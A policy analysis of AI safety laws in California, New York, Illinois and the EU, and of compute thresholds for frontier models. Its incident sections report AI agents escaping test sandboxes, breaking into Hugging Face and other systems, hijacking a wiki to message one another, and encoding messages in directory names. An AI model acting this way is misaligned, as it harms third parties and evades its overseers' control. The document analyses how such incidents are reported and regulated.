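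Late amendments limited some categories of reportable incidents to cases of actual harm, which removed many events from the reporting duty. If a foreign intelligence service steals a frontier model's weights and nobody is hurt, the developer does not have to report the theft, even though the thief could later use the model without its safeguards. This seems a serious mistake, since a warning is most useful before anyone is injured. A spokesperson for Cal OES told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that the law was not meant to cover all cyber incidents at AI companies. That is a fair reason to leave out minor breaches, but not the theft of a frontier model's weights.

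The public cannot request incident reports, but Cal OES and the attorney general may share them with the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* contrasts this with ordinary hacking, where California requires companies to disclose data breaches publicly.

### What the public cannot yet know

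Cal OES must send its first annual report to the governor and legislature by 1 January 2027. The State of California's register of reports due to the legislature lists that deadline and one for each year up to 2038, under the entry *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. Until the first report appears, outsiders can't tell whether developers have reported any critical safety incidents, or how many.

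The report may not contain much information even then. Cal OES must combine the incidents and remove identifying details, which will be difficult if only one or two companies have filed. CalMatters, a non-profit news organisation, notes that readers won't learn which models were involved. A total of zero would also be hard to interpret, because the law does not require companies to report every serious failure.

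The quarterly summaries are even less visible. Cal OES's annual report covers only critical safety incidents, so it may not reveal whether any developer has sent a summary. Cal OES could safely release how many developers have filed and how many were late. The attorney general will publish a separate anonymised report on whistleblower complaints, also starting in 2027.

Compliance with the publication rules is easier to check, but SB 53 does not require any agency to list covered developers or confirm that each has posted a framework. An outsider has to estimate which companies have passed 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue, search their websites and work out when each document appeared. A company that posted its framework a few weeks late might go unnoticed.

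Most leading developers probably had a framework ready on 1 January 2026, since the legislature had found that they were already publishing frameworks voluntarily. OpenAI had one, the Preparedness Framework. But Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at a hearing on 10 August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to Mission Local. Her remark suggests that legislators lacked basic information about compliance more than seven months after the law took effect, though it is not evidence that any particular company broke the law.

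### Whistleblowers and penalties

Employees could fill some of these gaps. SB 53 bars frontier developers from silencing or punishing a "covered employee" who reports a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The employee can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates on the investigation to anyone who uses it.

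California's whistleblower protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. It probably doesn't cover an engineer who trains models but has no safety role. A contractor hired to test a model is probably excluded too, because the legislature removed contractors from the bill. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticised these late changes.

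"Illusion" is too strong a word, because older California law already protects employees generally when they report suspected violations of law, including violations of SB 53, to certain authorities. SB 53 adds protection for reporting a danger that breaks no law, which matters because few AI safety practices are legally required. But the engineers and contractors whom the new protection leaves out may be the people best placed to notice such a danger.

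Only the attorney general can seek civil penalties, which depend on the severity of the violation and are capped at $1 million per violation. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, an earlier version allowed $10 million, or 2% of a year's revenue for a company earning $500 million. Penalties for several violations would add up, but a company that has spent $70 million or more on computing for one model is unlikely to delay the model's release to avoid a single penalty.

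The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about whether they follow their frameworks. It exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith. That exemption, another late amendment, matters to the first public dispute over compliance.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk under the Preparedness Framework. Within days the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without safeguards the framework required (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

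The missing safeguards are meant to stop a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developer did not intend, from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project read the framework as requiring them for any model with high cybersecurity risk.

OpenAI replied that the safeguards were required only when high cybersecurity risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability in tests and that its internal experts agreed. The company conceded that its framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report published with the model.

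Critics disputed both parts of this reply. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the wording did not look ambiguous to him. Encode had sponsored SB 53, so he was not neutral. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not be sure the model lacked autonomy, because a less advanced predecessor had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks independently. OpenAI said it had no definitive test of long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes.

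OpenAI's argument is weakest on timing, because the company could have corrected any unclear wording in the framework before the release, when the correction would not have looked like an excuse. Its explanation that the safeguards apply only to models with both abilities is plausible as a safety policy, since a model that can hack but cannot work alone for long is easier to control. Legal compliance, however, depends on what the published framework required on the day of the release.

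The good-faith exemption applies to the ban on misleading statements but not to the separate duty to comply with the framework. OpenAI's claim of ambiguity could therefore be a good defence against the charge that it misled the public, but a weaker one against the charge that it failed to follow its own rules. A court would first have to decide what the framework requires, and companies don't usually write frameworks for courts to interpret.

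SB 53 could also make such cases rare by giving a developer 30 days to publish a change to its framework. A developer could apparently drop a safeguard, release a model the next day and disclose the change four weeks later. It would have to justify the change, but SB 53 does not define what counts as a good justification.

The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny an investigation. No penalty case over GPT-5.3-Codex appears to have become public by early December 2026. The office may have found no violation or may still be investigating. Attorney General Rob Bonta later announced an investigation of OpenAI over a different matter, in which its AI agents hacked Hugging Face. Cal OES said the hacking "did not meet the threshold" for an incident report.

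### New York's version

New York's legislature passed its RAISE Act in June 2025, before California enacted SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after legislators agreed to rewrite much of it. She objected that the original would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026.

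New York's amended RAISE Act uses the same compute and revenue tests as California's law and requires the same frameworks and release reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A company that already complies in California can therefore reuse most of its documents.

Incident reporting is the main exception. After discovering a critical safety incident, a developer has 72 hours to report it under New York's law and 15 days under California's. A company covered by both laws has to meet the shorter deadline and could send California the same report. New York's rule may therefore speed up reporting in California too, although a report written within three days will often have to leave out the cause of the incident.

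New York's new office will also be part of a different kind of agency, the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine reports that the department has broad power to write rules under the act. By contrast, SB 53's section on incident reports lets Cal OES write rules mainly to accept an equivalent federal reporting system in place of the state's. Davis Polk, another law firm, says New York's office can enforce some duties, while the attorney general enforces others.

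This could make New York's law more demanding than its text suggests. The office might, for example, specify how much detail an incident report needs, which California's statute leaves vague. The office has no record yet because developers have no obligations to it until January.

### Illinois adds an audit

Illinois became the third state with a frontier law when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026 (WGLT, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026). The act's definitions and most of its duties are nearly identical to those in the California and New York laws, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. OpenAI has endorsed the three laws as the basis for a national standard, an approach it calls "reverse federalism".

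The Illinois law goes further by requiring large developers to have an independent outsider audit their safety practices every year (Edinger, 2026, *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*). California's legislature dropped a similar requirement, which would have started in 2030, from SB 53. Auditors under the Illinois law might have been able to examine OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.3-Codex, for instance, while the Midas Project had to rely on what the company published.

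California has since moved towards audits without requiring developers to get them. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) describes two new laws. SB 813 lets the state approve independent organisations to verify AI systems, with criteria for choosing them due by 1 May 2027. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors from 2029. A completed audit may help a developer if someone sues over harm its model caused.

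Lawmakers in other states have proposed similar bills. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, cites bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as signs of an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks.

### Whether disclosure is enough

Supporters of these laws argue that they make voluntary promises enforceable. Before 2026, a company that ignored its own safety framework risked bad publicity. In California it now also risks a penalty and an investigation in which it may have to explain itself under oath. Outsiders can also identify possible violations without a state inspector, as they did when they compared a written promise with the release of GPT-5.3-Codex and alleged a violation.

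A second argument is that legislators don't yet know enough to write good technical rules. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and colleagues (2026), argues that SB 53 produces evidence for later policy because companies design their own precautions and must disclose the results, which public bodies can then check. One of the report's writers now works at Cal OES and another at Anthropic, so they know the subject well but are not fully independent of it.

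One objection is that a company can promise very little. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, complained of "how low the floor SB 53 sets is". Making promises enforceable could lead companies to promise even less, because their lawyers now have a reason to replace "we will" with "we may". A company that commits to ten specific tests takes on more legal risk than a rival that commits to "appropriate testing".

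Supporters can reply that even a weak framework is public, so customers, journalists and employees can compare it with a competitor's. A developer that weakens its framework also has to publish a reason, and the ten required subjects make it harder to avoid a topic altogether. This argument is somewhat persuasive for large companies that sell to banks and governments, but much less so for a company whose customers choose mainly on price or performance.

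Verifying compliance is the harder problem. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argued that the law offers no systematic way to check compliance and would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Events in 2026 largely support this, since the one detailed public allegation came from a watchdog group. Ziosi and colleagues envisage government bodies verifying companies' claims, but SB 53 gives Cal OES no routine inspection power comparable to the EU's power to evaluate models.

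Rishi Bommasani, a lead author of the expert report that SB 53 drew on, told CalMatters before the law took effect that its impact would depend heavily on the agencies enforcing it and their resources. Only three of the 13 companies his Stanford group had studied regularly reported incidents.

Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* defends the law's limited scope, provided that the state keeps its definition of "frontier" up to date. A narrow law spares smaller companies from paperwork, but how many companies it covers is a separate choice from how much it requires of each. California could thoroughly audit five developers without placing any requirements on start-ups.

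*OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026) reports that by the summer of 2026 OpenAI wanted SB 53 "amended to expand safeguards". In July, Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, still called it strong but told KQED that the work was not finished. He had proposed outside audits and a shutdown capability in an earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024.

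Newsom now favours several of the same ideas. In September 2026 he ordered state agencies to draw up recommendations, which he released on 18 November. Under the recommendations, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set baseline safety standards and require independent testing throughout training and release. Developers would have to report more kinds of incident, and officials could order an emergency shutdown or cap the use of AI to design its successors.

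The proposals address the main objections to SB 53, because a company could no longer set its own minimum or be the only one checking its compliance. But they are recommendations, and most would need new legislation. Moses notes that California bills usually take effect the following January unless two-thirds of legislators vote to make them urgent. A bill passed in 2027 would therefore normally not bind developers until January 2028.

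## Reporting the 2026 incidents in which AI agents left their test environments

The first difficult cases for the duty to report incidents came in July 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computer systems during internal tests. OpenAI filed a report on its case with the EU's AI Office, while California's Office of Emergency Services said the same events fell below the state's threshold for reporting. The European Commission has since questioned both companies, but lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers a model that its developer is still testing.

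### The events and the disclosures

Developers measure how well an agent can hack by giving it practice targets inside a sandbox, a closed computing environment without open internet access. They may switch off some safeguards to find out the most a model could do. In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI models got out of their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to find the answers to their test. OpenAI (2026) called this "an unprecedented cyber incident".

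The agents ran on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI had never planned to release. Agents running on the research model carried out the main attack. Most of this table's dates up to 26 August come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary of the company's investigation.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices an agent exchanging messages with others, and some forbidden internet access |
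| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after agents overload an internal service; it later rebuilds the service and resumes the tests |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's servers |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in, without knowing who was responsible |
| 19 July | A security alert prompts OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in |
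| 21 July | OpenAI announces its role |
| 30 July | Anthropic announces that Claude models broke into three companies' systems during tests |
| 31 July | Commission officials say both companies had told them before going public |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its full technical report |
| 5 September | OpenAI confirms that its agents took over a German-language wiki in the spring |
| 11 September | Independent researchers reveal that OpenAI agents targeted RubyGems, a software registry, in May |
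| 18 September | Google announces that a Gemini model entered three companies' systems during a test |

Hugging Face had already gone to law enforcement when it announced the break-in, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's own alert came eight days after the agents got in. In all three OpenAI cases, outsiders told the public about the incident before the company did. This is a problem for any law that relies on developers to report incidents, because they can't report incidents they haven't noticed.

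### Who told the Commission

EU politicians and officials have given different accounts of how the EU learned about the Hugging Face break-in. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act, complained that the EU had found out from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese news outlet Yicai. But a Commission official told reporters on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had informed the Commission about the incidents "bilaterally before they become public", according to Foo's Reuters report, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

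The official's account is probably right, because the Commission knows what messages it received. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* also confirms that OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the AI Office. But the Commission had a reason to present its system as working, because its enforcement powers were due to start two days later. Neither the Commission nor OpenAI appears to have published the first message or its date.

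OpenAI can't have given the Commission much warning of its role. It linked its agents to the Hugging Face incident on 20 July and announced this in a blog post the next day, so officials may have had only a few hours' notice. Benifei could easily have learned of it from the post, because the AI Act requires a provider to inform the AI Office but not members of the European Parliament.

The official also said that the companies would "report to us more information", which suggests that the first notices were brief. Public evidence shows that Anthropic briefed the Commission, but not whether it filed a formal incident report.

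### Applying the EU's definition

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay". According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission published a template for these reports in November 2025 and said that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing.

An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to one of four kinds of harm, which Agent Liability EU summarises in a guide to the law. The Hugging Face break-in fits none of them clearly:

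- **Death or serious damage to health.** Nobody has reported any.
- **Serious disruption of critical infrastructure.** Many AI developers depend on Hugging Face, but it isn't a power grid or a hospital. OpenAI's account also describes a break-in, not a long outage.
- **Violation of legal duties that protect fundamental rights.** The agents obtained what OpenAI calls "limited private data". If this included personal information, the break-in might qualify through data protection law.
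- **Serious damage to property or the environment.** Hugging Face had to investigate and repair its systems. It is debatable whether that cost was serious, or whether copying data damages property at all.

The Code of Practice gives signatories five days to report a cybersecurity breach and 15 days to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. OpenAI has signed the Code, and an intrusion into its research systems and another company's servers is a cybersecurity breach in the ordinary sense. Herbosch (2026) also concludes in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the incident was reportable, but warns that future ones may not be.

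If the five days began on 20 July, when OpenAI understood what had happened, its report was due by 25 July. If they began on 5 July, when OpenAI first treated the agents' activity as a security incident, the report was due by 10 July, one day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. A report by then could have alerted the AI Office before another company was harmed. But OpenAI says the leaders handling the 5 July incident did not know about the agents' messages to each other or understand their significance, so the Code probably did not require a report at that stage.

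### Whether the Act covers a model before release

OpenAI may have been able to avoid reporting altogether, because the AI Act exempts research, testing and development of models that a company has not placed on the market or put into service. The exemption does not cover real-world testing, according to MLex (2026), but it is unclear whether it still applies when a model escapes from a closed test and affects real systems. A company could argue that it does, because the company never decided to run a test in the real world.

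The exemption fits the research model fairly well, because OpenAI never meant to sell it. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that the difficulty arises because the Act is product legislation, built around the moment when a company puts something on the market.

The exemption is much harder to apply to GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available in Europe, as the European DIGITAL SME Alliance pointed out. Its agents played a smaller part, but they repeated one of the attacks and copied some private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. OpenAI was using the model with weaker safeguards than its customers get, but the model was still on the market.

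The Commission has offered two broader arguments. It told MLex that internal use, including tests like these, might count as placing a model on the market, and that it would judge each incident separately. It told Soares that providers must assess and reduce risks across a model's whole life, "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". The second argument works for a model that is later released, but it doesn't explain why the duties would apply to one that a company keeps for research and then shuts down.

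Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, said that judging cases one by one was "not enough for legal certainty". He wants the Commission to explain how it reads the exemption, and thinks the Act would need updating if the exemption covered these events. Uuk told MLex that the Act cannot create a "regulatory black hole" once an experimental agent starts operating in the real world.

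Uuk's reading makes more sense as policy, because a break-in does the victim the same harm whether or not the model is on sale. But the Commission would have to defend its reading in court, and the exemption's text gives a developer a reasonable argument against it. If the research model had acted alone, OpenAI could plausibly have argued that it did not have to report the incident.

A reporting duty that began only at release would likely miss more of the most serious incidents over time. A company's strongest models are often the ones it has not released, and it may run them with fewer safeguards. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) expect the gap between internal and public models to widen as developers use AI to speed up their own research.

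### The German wiki and RubyGems

OpenAI's two spring incidents are harder to classify because they did less visible harm. In the first, agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and wrote about 18,000 posts, using it to pass messages to one another. Nobody has shown that they stole anything or caused measurable damage. The Next Web notes that the Code sets no obvious deadline for reporting such an event, even though the model did something its developer had not intended.

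News outlets disagree on whether OpenAI reported the wiki incident to the EU. The Next Web, citing Reuters, wrote that Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier had confirmed a filing but would not give its date. Euractiv wrote on 18 September that OpenAI had not reported the incident. Both outlets link the matter to the same Commission warning that incident reports are "not just a tick-box", so one of them may have confused the wiki incident with another. The Commission could resolve this by publishing a list of the reports it has received, with dates.

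A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the RubyGems incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report. The registry stopped accepting new accounts for four days from 12 May and deleted over 500 malicious files, according to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (2026). OpenAI said its agents had used the site only to reach the internet for harmless tasks, and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim that the agents had tried to exploit security flaws.

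Soares said the Act required the missing report, but the spokesperson is not reported as saying so. Euractiv says the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be. Four days without new accounts is a nuisance for a software registry, but perhaps not "serious" damage. The case for a report is much stronger if the agents did plant malicious files or try to exploit a flaw.

On 16 September, OpenAI responded to the criticism by publishing its own framework for disclosing misaligned behaviour, along with several more cases. The framework could reveal events that the law misses, but it is voluntary and OpenAI can change it at any time.

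### Applying California's definition

California's SB 53 avoids the EU's problem with unreleased models. An incident report must state whether the event involved internal use of a frontier model, so the reporting duty clearly covers unreleased models. The problem with SB 53 is how much harm it requires before an incident must be reported.

Even if both OpenAI models took more than 10^26 operations to train, three of the four kinds of critical safety incident don't apply, because nobody was injured and the damage was far below $1 billion. One of the three, loss of control over a model, describes these events well but counts only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury.

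An incident must meet three conditions to count as the fourth kind. Arnold and Llerena applied them to the Hugging Face break-in in July, when the public knew little about it. OpenAI's August account adds some evidence.

| Condition | Evidence that the break-in met it | Reasons for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The model deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring | Agents bypassed restrictions and used unauthorised channels to communicate | They may have tried every available method without hiding anything |
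| This happened outside a test designed to provoke it | OpenAI was testing hacking inside a closed environment and did not intend an escape | The agents were taking a hacking test |
| It showed materially increased catastrophic risk | OpenAI called it a "warning shot" and said agents can now take dangerous actions that no human directed | Nobody was hurt, the known costs were limited, and most advances in AI add some risk |

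The second condition is probably met. Arnold and Llerena thought the third would be the hardest to satisfy, but OpenAI's August statement makes it easier to argue that it was met. California's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that evades its developer's control and could contribute to mass harm. OpenAI would have difficulty calling an event a warning to the world while also saying that it revealed no material increase in that risk.

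Deception now looks like the weakest part of the case. In its written reasoning, one agent called the attack on Hugging Face "arguably unauthorized", which suggests that it recognized the attack might not be allowed and continued anyway. That is different from concealing a violation. The agents also encoded messages in directory names, but perhaps only because they had no ordinary way to communicate.

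Cal OES's view that the break-in did not meet the threshold is therefore defensible, though not obviously correct. There is no publicly known incident report to the agency about any of these events. California keeps such reports confidential, so OpenAI or Anthropic may have filed one voluntarily without the public knowing.

Arnold and Llerena identify a deeper flaw in the definition. To know whether it must report, a developer has to decide whether a model deceived it and whether catastrophic risk has increased, but investigators often need the report to answer those questions. Arnold and Llerena would instead require reports of unexpected events that reveal dangerous abilities or security failures, and would include model theft and loss of control even when nobody is harmed. This would produce more reports, some of them trivial, but that seems acceptable when the form requires little more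 than a date and a short description.

The short form is a weakness. OpenAI's voluntary account in August described the early signs in May, the date of its first alert and what it thinks caused its agents to misbehave. SB 53 does not require a company to include any of this in its first report, although Cal OES could ask for more.

New York and Illinois use the same definition of a critical safety incident, so their laws would also have left unclear whether developers had to report these incidents. New York's 72-hour deadline matters only if an incident is reportable. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project told Fortune (2026) that the American transparency laws passed so far "wouldn't actually cover these events". He wants legislators to expand them because OpenAI's voluntary disclosures don't oblige other companies to report.

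### The Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

In its August requests, the Commission had asked some developers about security, outside testing and how they monitor models in use. In October it also sent OpenAI and Anthropic questions about the incidents. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of a Euronews report, the AI Office sent them because it found the documents the two companies had volunteered insufficient.

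Uuk's November newsletter cites a Commission spokesperson on what officials wanted to know:

- how many incidents there had been
- where they had affected the EU
- how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices

The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. The first reports and briefings probably lacked detail, because a good incident report would already have covered the effects on the EU and the corrective measures that the Commission asked about. Its question about the number of incidents suggests that officials were not confident they had heard about every one, and after RubyGems they had good reason to doubt it.

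Both companies have replied. A Commission spokesperson said in early December that it was "currently assessing" their answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Stanciuc also cites a Bloomberg report, based on people familiar with the matter, that the Commission is preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them in December or January.

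The investigations may not depend on the definition of a serious incident. Bloomberg's sources said the break-ins could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. That would let the Commission examine why the companies' sandboxes failed, which matters more than whether the companies reported the incidents on time. The Commission would still have to overcome the research exemption.

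Timing could also help the companies. The Hugging Face break-in and Anthropic's disclosure both came before 2 August, when the Commission gained the power to fine providers. The duties already applied to new models, but a company could argue that it should not be fined for conduct before that date. The Commission would have a stronger case if the company still had not corrected a risk or filed a required report after 2 August.

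Even in a successful case, the Commission's power to order a model off the market might not be the most useful remedy, because OpenAI had never put the research model on sale and had already deactivated it. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a provider can say it has shut down one model and moved to another. He suggested checking whether signatories had kept their promises under the Code, such as reassessing risks after a serious incident, and perhaps restricting models' internet access until the company fixes the problem.

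### Inquiries in the United States

American officials have relied on laws that don't depend on training compute. The Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer-protection agency, subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in an inquiry into possible violations of consumer law, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The agency can investigate unfair or deceptive practices at almost any kind of company, so it doesn't have to show that a model passed 10^26 operations or that an event met California's definition.

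A subpoena can also produce far more detail than SB 53's short form. But the FTC has to connect what it finds to consumers. A company might have deceived its customers if it told them its tests were secure when they were not. A break-in at another technology company is harder to treat as a consumer matter. California's attorney general is also investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in.

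Members of Congress from both parties responded to the break-in by proposing an AI Kill Switch Act. It would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down or slow a dangerous model, according to OECD's *OpenAI Cyber Incident Spurs US 'AI Kill Switch' Legislation* (2026). Officials could use that power only if they learned of an incident while it was still happening. Hugging Face had contained the break-in before OpenAI's own security alert.

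## Which models and firms the thresholds caught and missed

No regulator has published a list of the models whose training compute exceeds a legal threshold. As the best substitute, the research group Epoch AI counted 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP by mid-2025. Some of them were already far behind the best models, and some capable models had used less than 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission has been considering a new threshold since at least July 2025 but does not appear to have adopted one.

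### Models above 10^25

Epoch looked for candidates among recent releases from the largest developers, models with high benchmark scores, and popular open models. It found them at 12 firms:

| Firm | Country | Models | Largest with an estimate (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | US | 8 | GPT-4.5: 6.4 × 10^25 |
| Google | US and UK | 6 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra: 5.0 × 10^25 |
| Anthropic | US | 5 | Claude Opus 4: 1.5 × 10^26 |
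| Meta | US | 2 | Llama 4 Behemoth, then still in training: 5.2 × 10^25 |
| xAI | US | 2 | Grok-3: 4.6 × 10^26 |
| Inflection | US | 2 | Inflection-2 and Inflection-2.5: 1.0 × 10^25 each |
| Nvidia | US | 1 | Nemotron-4 340B: 1.8 × 10^25 |
| Zhipu | China | 2 | GLM-4-Plus: 3.6 × 10^25 |
| ByteDance | China | 1 | Doubao-pro: 2.5 × 10^25 |
| Huawei | China | 1 | Pangu Ultra: 1.1 × 10^25 |
| Mistral AI | France | 2 | Mistral Large 2: 2.1 × 10^25 |
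| Aramco | Saudi Arabia | 1 | Metabrain AI: 1.1 × 10^25 |

American firms made 26 of the 33 models, counting Google's, and Chinese firms made four. When EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, developers had announced about four of the 33: GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, Inflection-2 and Gemini 1.0 Ultra. The total grew about eightfold in a year and a half. It must be higher now, and in April 2026 observers expected tens more within months.

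Most of the estimates are rough, and Epoch rates only nine as high-precision. Eight models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, have no figure. Epoch included them because they perform well and their developers had enough chips for a run that large.

When a developer discloses too little to calculate training compute directly, Epoch often estimates it from benchmark scores. When Epoch tested this method on models with known totals, the estimates were off by an average factor of 2.2. The method wrongly placed Qwen-2.5 72B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, above the EU threshold, estimating 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24.

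Even GPT-4 is not certain to exceed 10^25. An older Epoch table, *Compute-intensive models*, gives a central estimate of 2.1 × 10^25, with a 90% range from 8.2 × 10^24 to 4.4 × 10^25. The same table marks the figure for Doubao-pro as speculative, although the newer list rates an identical figure as high-precision. Epoch also names 22 other models that it thinks are below 10^25 but that could be above it.

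The legal count could differ from Epoch's for other reasons. Epoch lists o1 and o3 separately from GPT-4o. If OpenAI built them from GPT-4o's pre-training run, the Commission would treat all three as one model. EU law also applies only to models on the EU market, and some of the Chinese and Saudi models may never have been available there. Six of the estimates are within 30% of the threshold, the margin of error the Commission allows providers.

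### Models above 10^26

Only two models on the mid-2025 list, xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, have estimates above the American threshold. Grok-3 is well above it. Claude Opus 4 is less certain, because Epoch AI thinks Anthropic probably used between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch has since named xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. All three models are American.

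There are probably many more models above 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (May 2025) projected that about 10 notable models would pass that threshold by 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Epoch estimated the size of each year's largest training run from spending, chip prices and the length of runs, then assumed that other models would trail it roughly as they had since 2010.

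The forecast for the start of 2027 ranges from about 10 models, if investment stalls, to about 80, if it booms and spreads to more developers. Outsiders can't check this forecast properly because developers disclose so little. Even for 2023, Epoch had compute figures for only 44 of 70 notable base models.

Outsiders mostly guess the training compute of the newest models from the size of data centres. *My picture of the present in AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts Anthropic's Claude Mythos at about 10^27 FLOP. It assumes that a leading company could devote the equivalent of around 200,000 H100 chips to one model for three months. At 40% utilisation and 8-bit precision, that gives 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP. The calculation shows what Anthropic could have used, which is weaker evidence than a statement of what it used.

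We therefore can't tell from public figures how many firms California's law covers. Mythos is very likely above 10^26 operations, and OpenAI and Google probably have models above that threshold by now. But none of those two companies' models on the mid-2025 list has a public estimate that reaches it, and SB 53 does not require developers to publish their compute totals.

### Old models above the EU line

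The largest known training run used about 50 times as much compute as the EU threshold. Epoch estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a model that matches the largest run today will have used a tenth as much compute as the largest run about 17 months later.

The EU threshold now catches models such as Saudi oil company Aramco's Metabrain AI, whose estimated training compute is about 2% of Grok 4's. If Aramco offered it in the EU, the law would presume that it matched or exceeded the world's most advanced models. Inflection-2 and the first Mistral Large are in much the same position.

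The AI Office's safety unit is small, so the time its officials spend on the risk assessments of these weak models also leaves less time for stronger ones. This problem will get worse as tens more models cross the threshold, some from companies that have never dealt with the office.

Whether it is a mistake to cover such models depends on what the threshold is for. The Act compares a model with the most advanced ones, and by that standard GPT-4 should no longer be covered. But GPT-4 did not become less useful to a criminal when better models appeared, although defences may have improved. Training methods improve, so a new model trained with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP is probably stronger than GPT-4 was in 2023. The threshold should therefore fall over time if its purpose is to catch a fixed level of danger, but rise if its purpose is to keep officials focused on the frontier.

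Erben and colleagues recommend using compute to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, because better methods keep reducing the compute needed for any given ability. By mid-2025, more models than that had crossed the EU threshold, at least if old models stay in the count.

### Capable models below the line

Qwen-2.5 72B used slightly too little training compute for the EU presumption to apply, but its benchmark scores were typical of a model trained with about twice as much. DeepSeek-V2, another Chinese model, used 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP and scored like a model trained with 4.6 × 10^24. None of Epoch's 33 models came from Alibaba or DeepSeek, though some of their models could be among the 22 uncertain cases. Both companies release model weights for anyone to download, which makes it more serious when a threshold misses one of their models.

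The thresholds probably also miss smaller versions of leading models. Epoch thinks that OpenAI's o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini were all trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, although the larger versions probably used more. Distillation or reinforcement learning can make such models stronger than would be expected from their compute.

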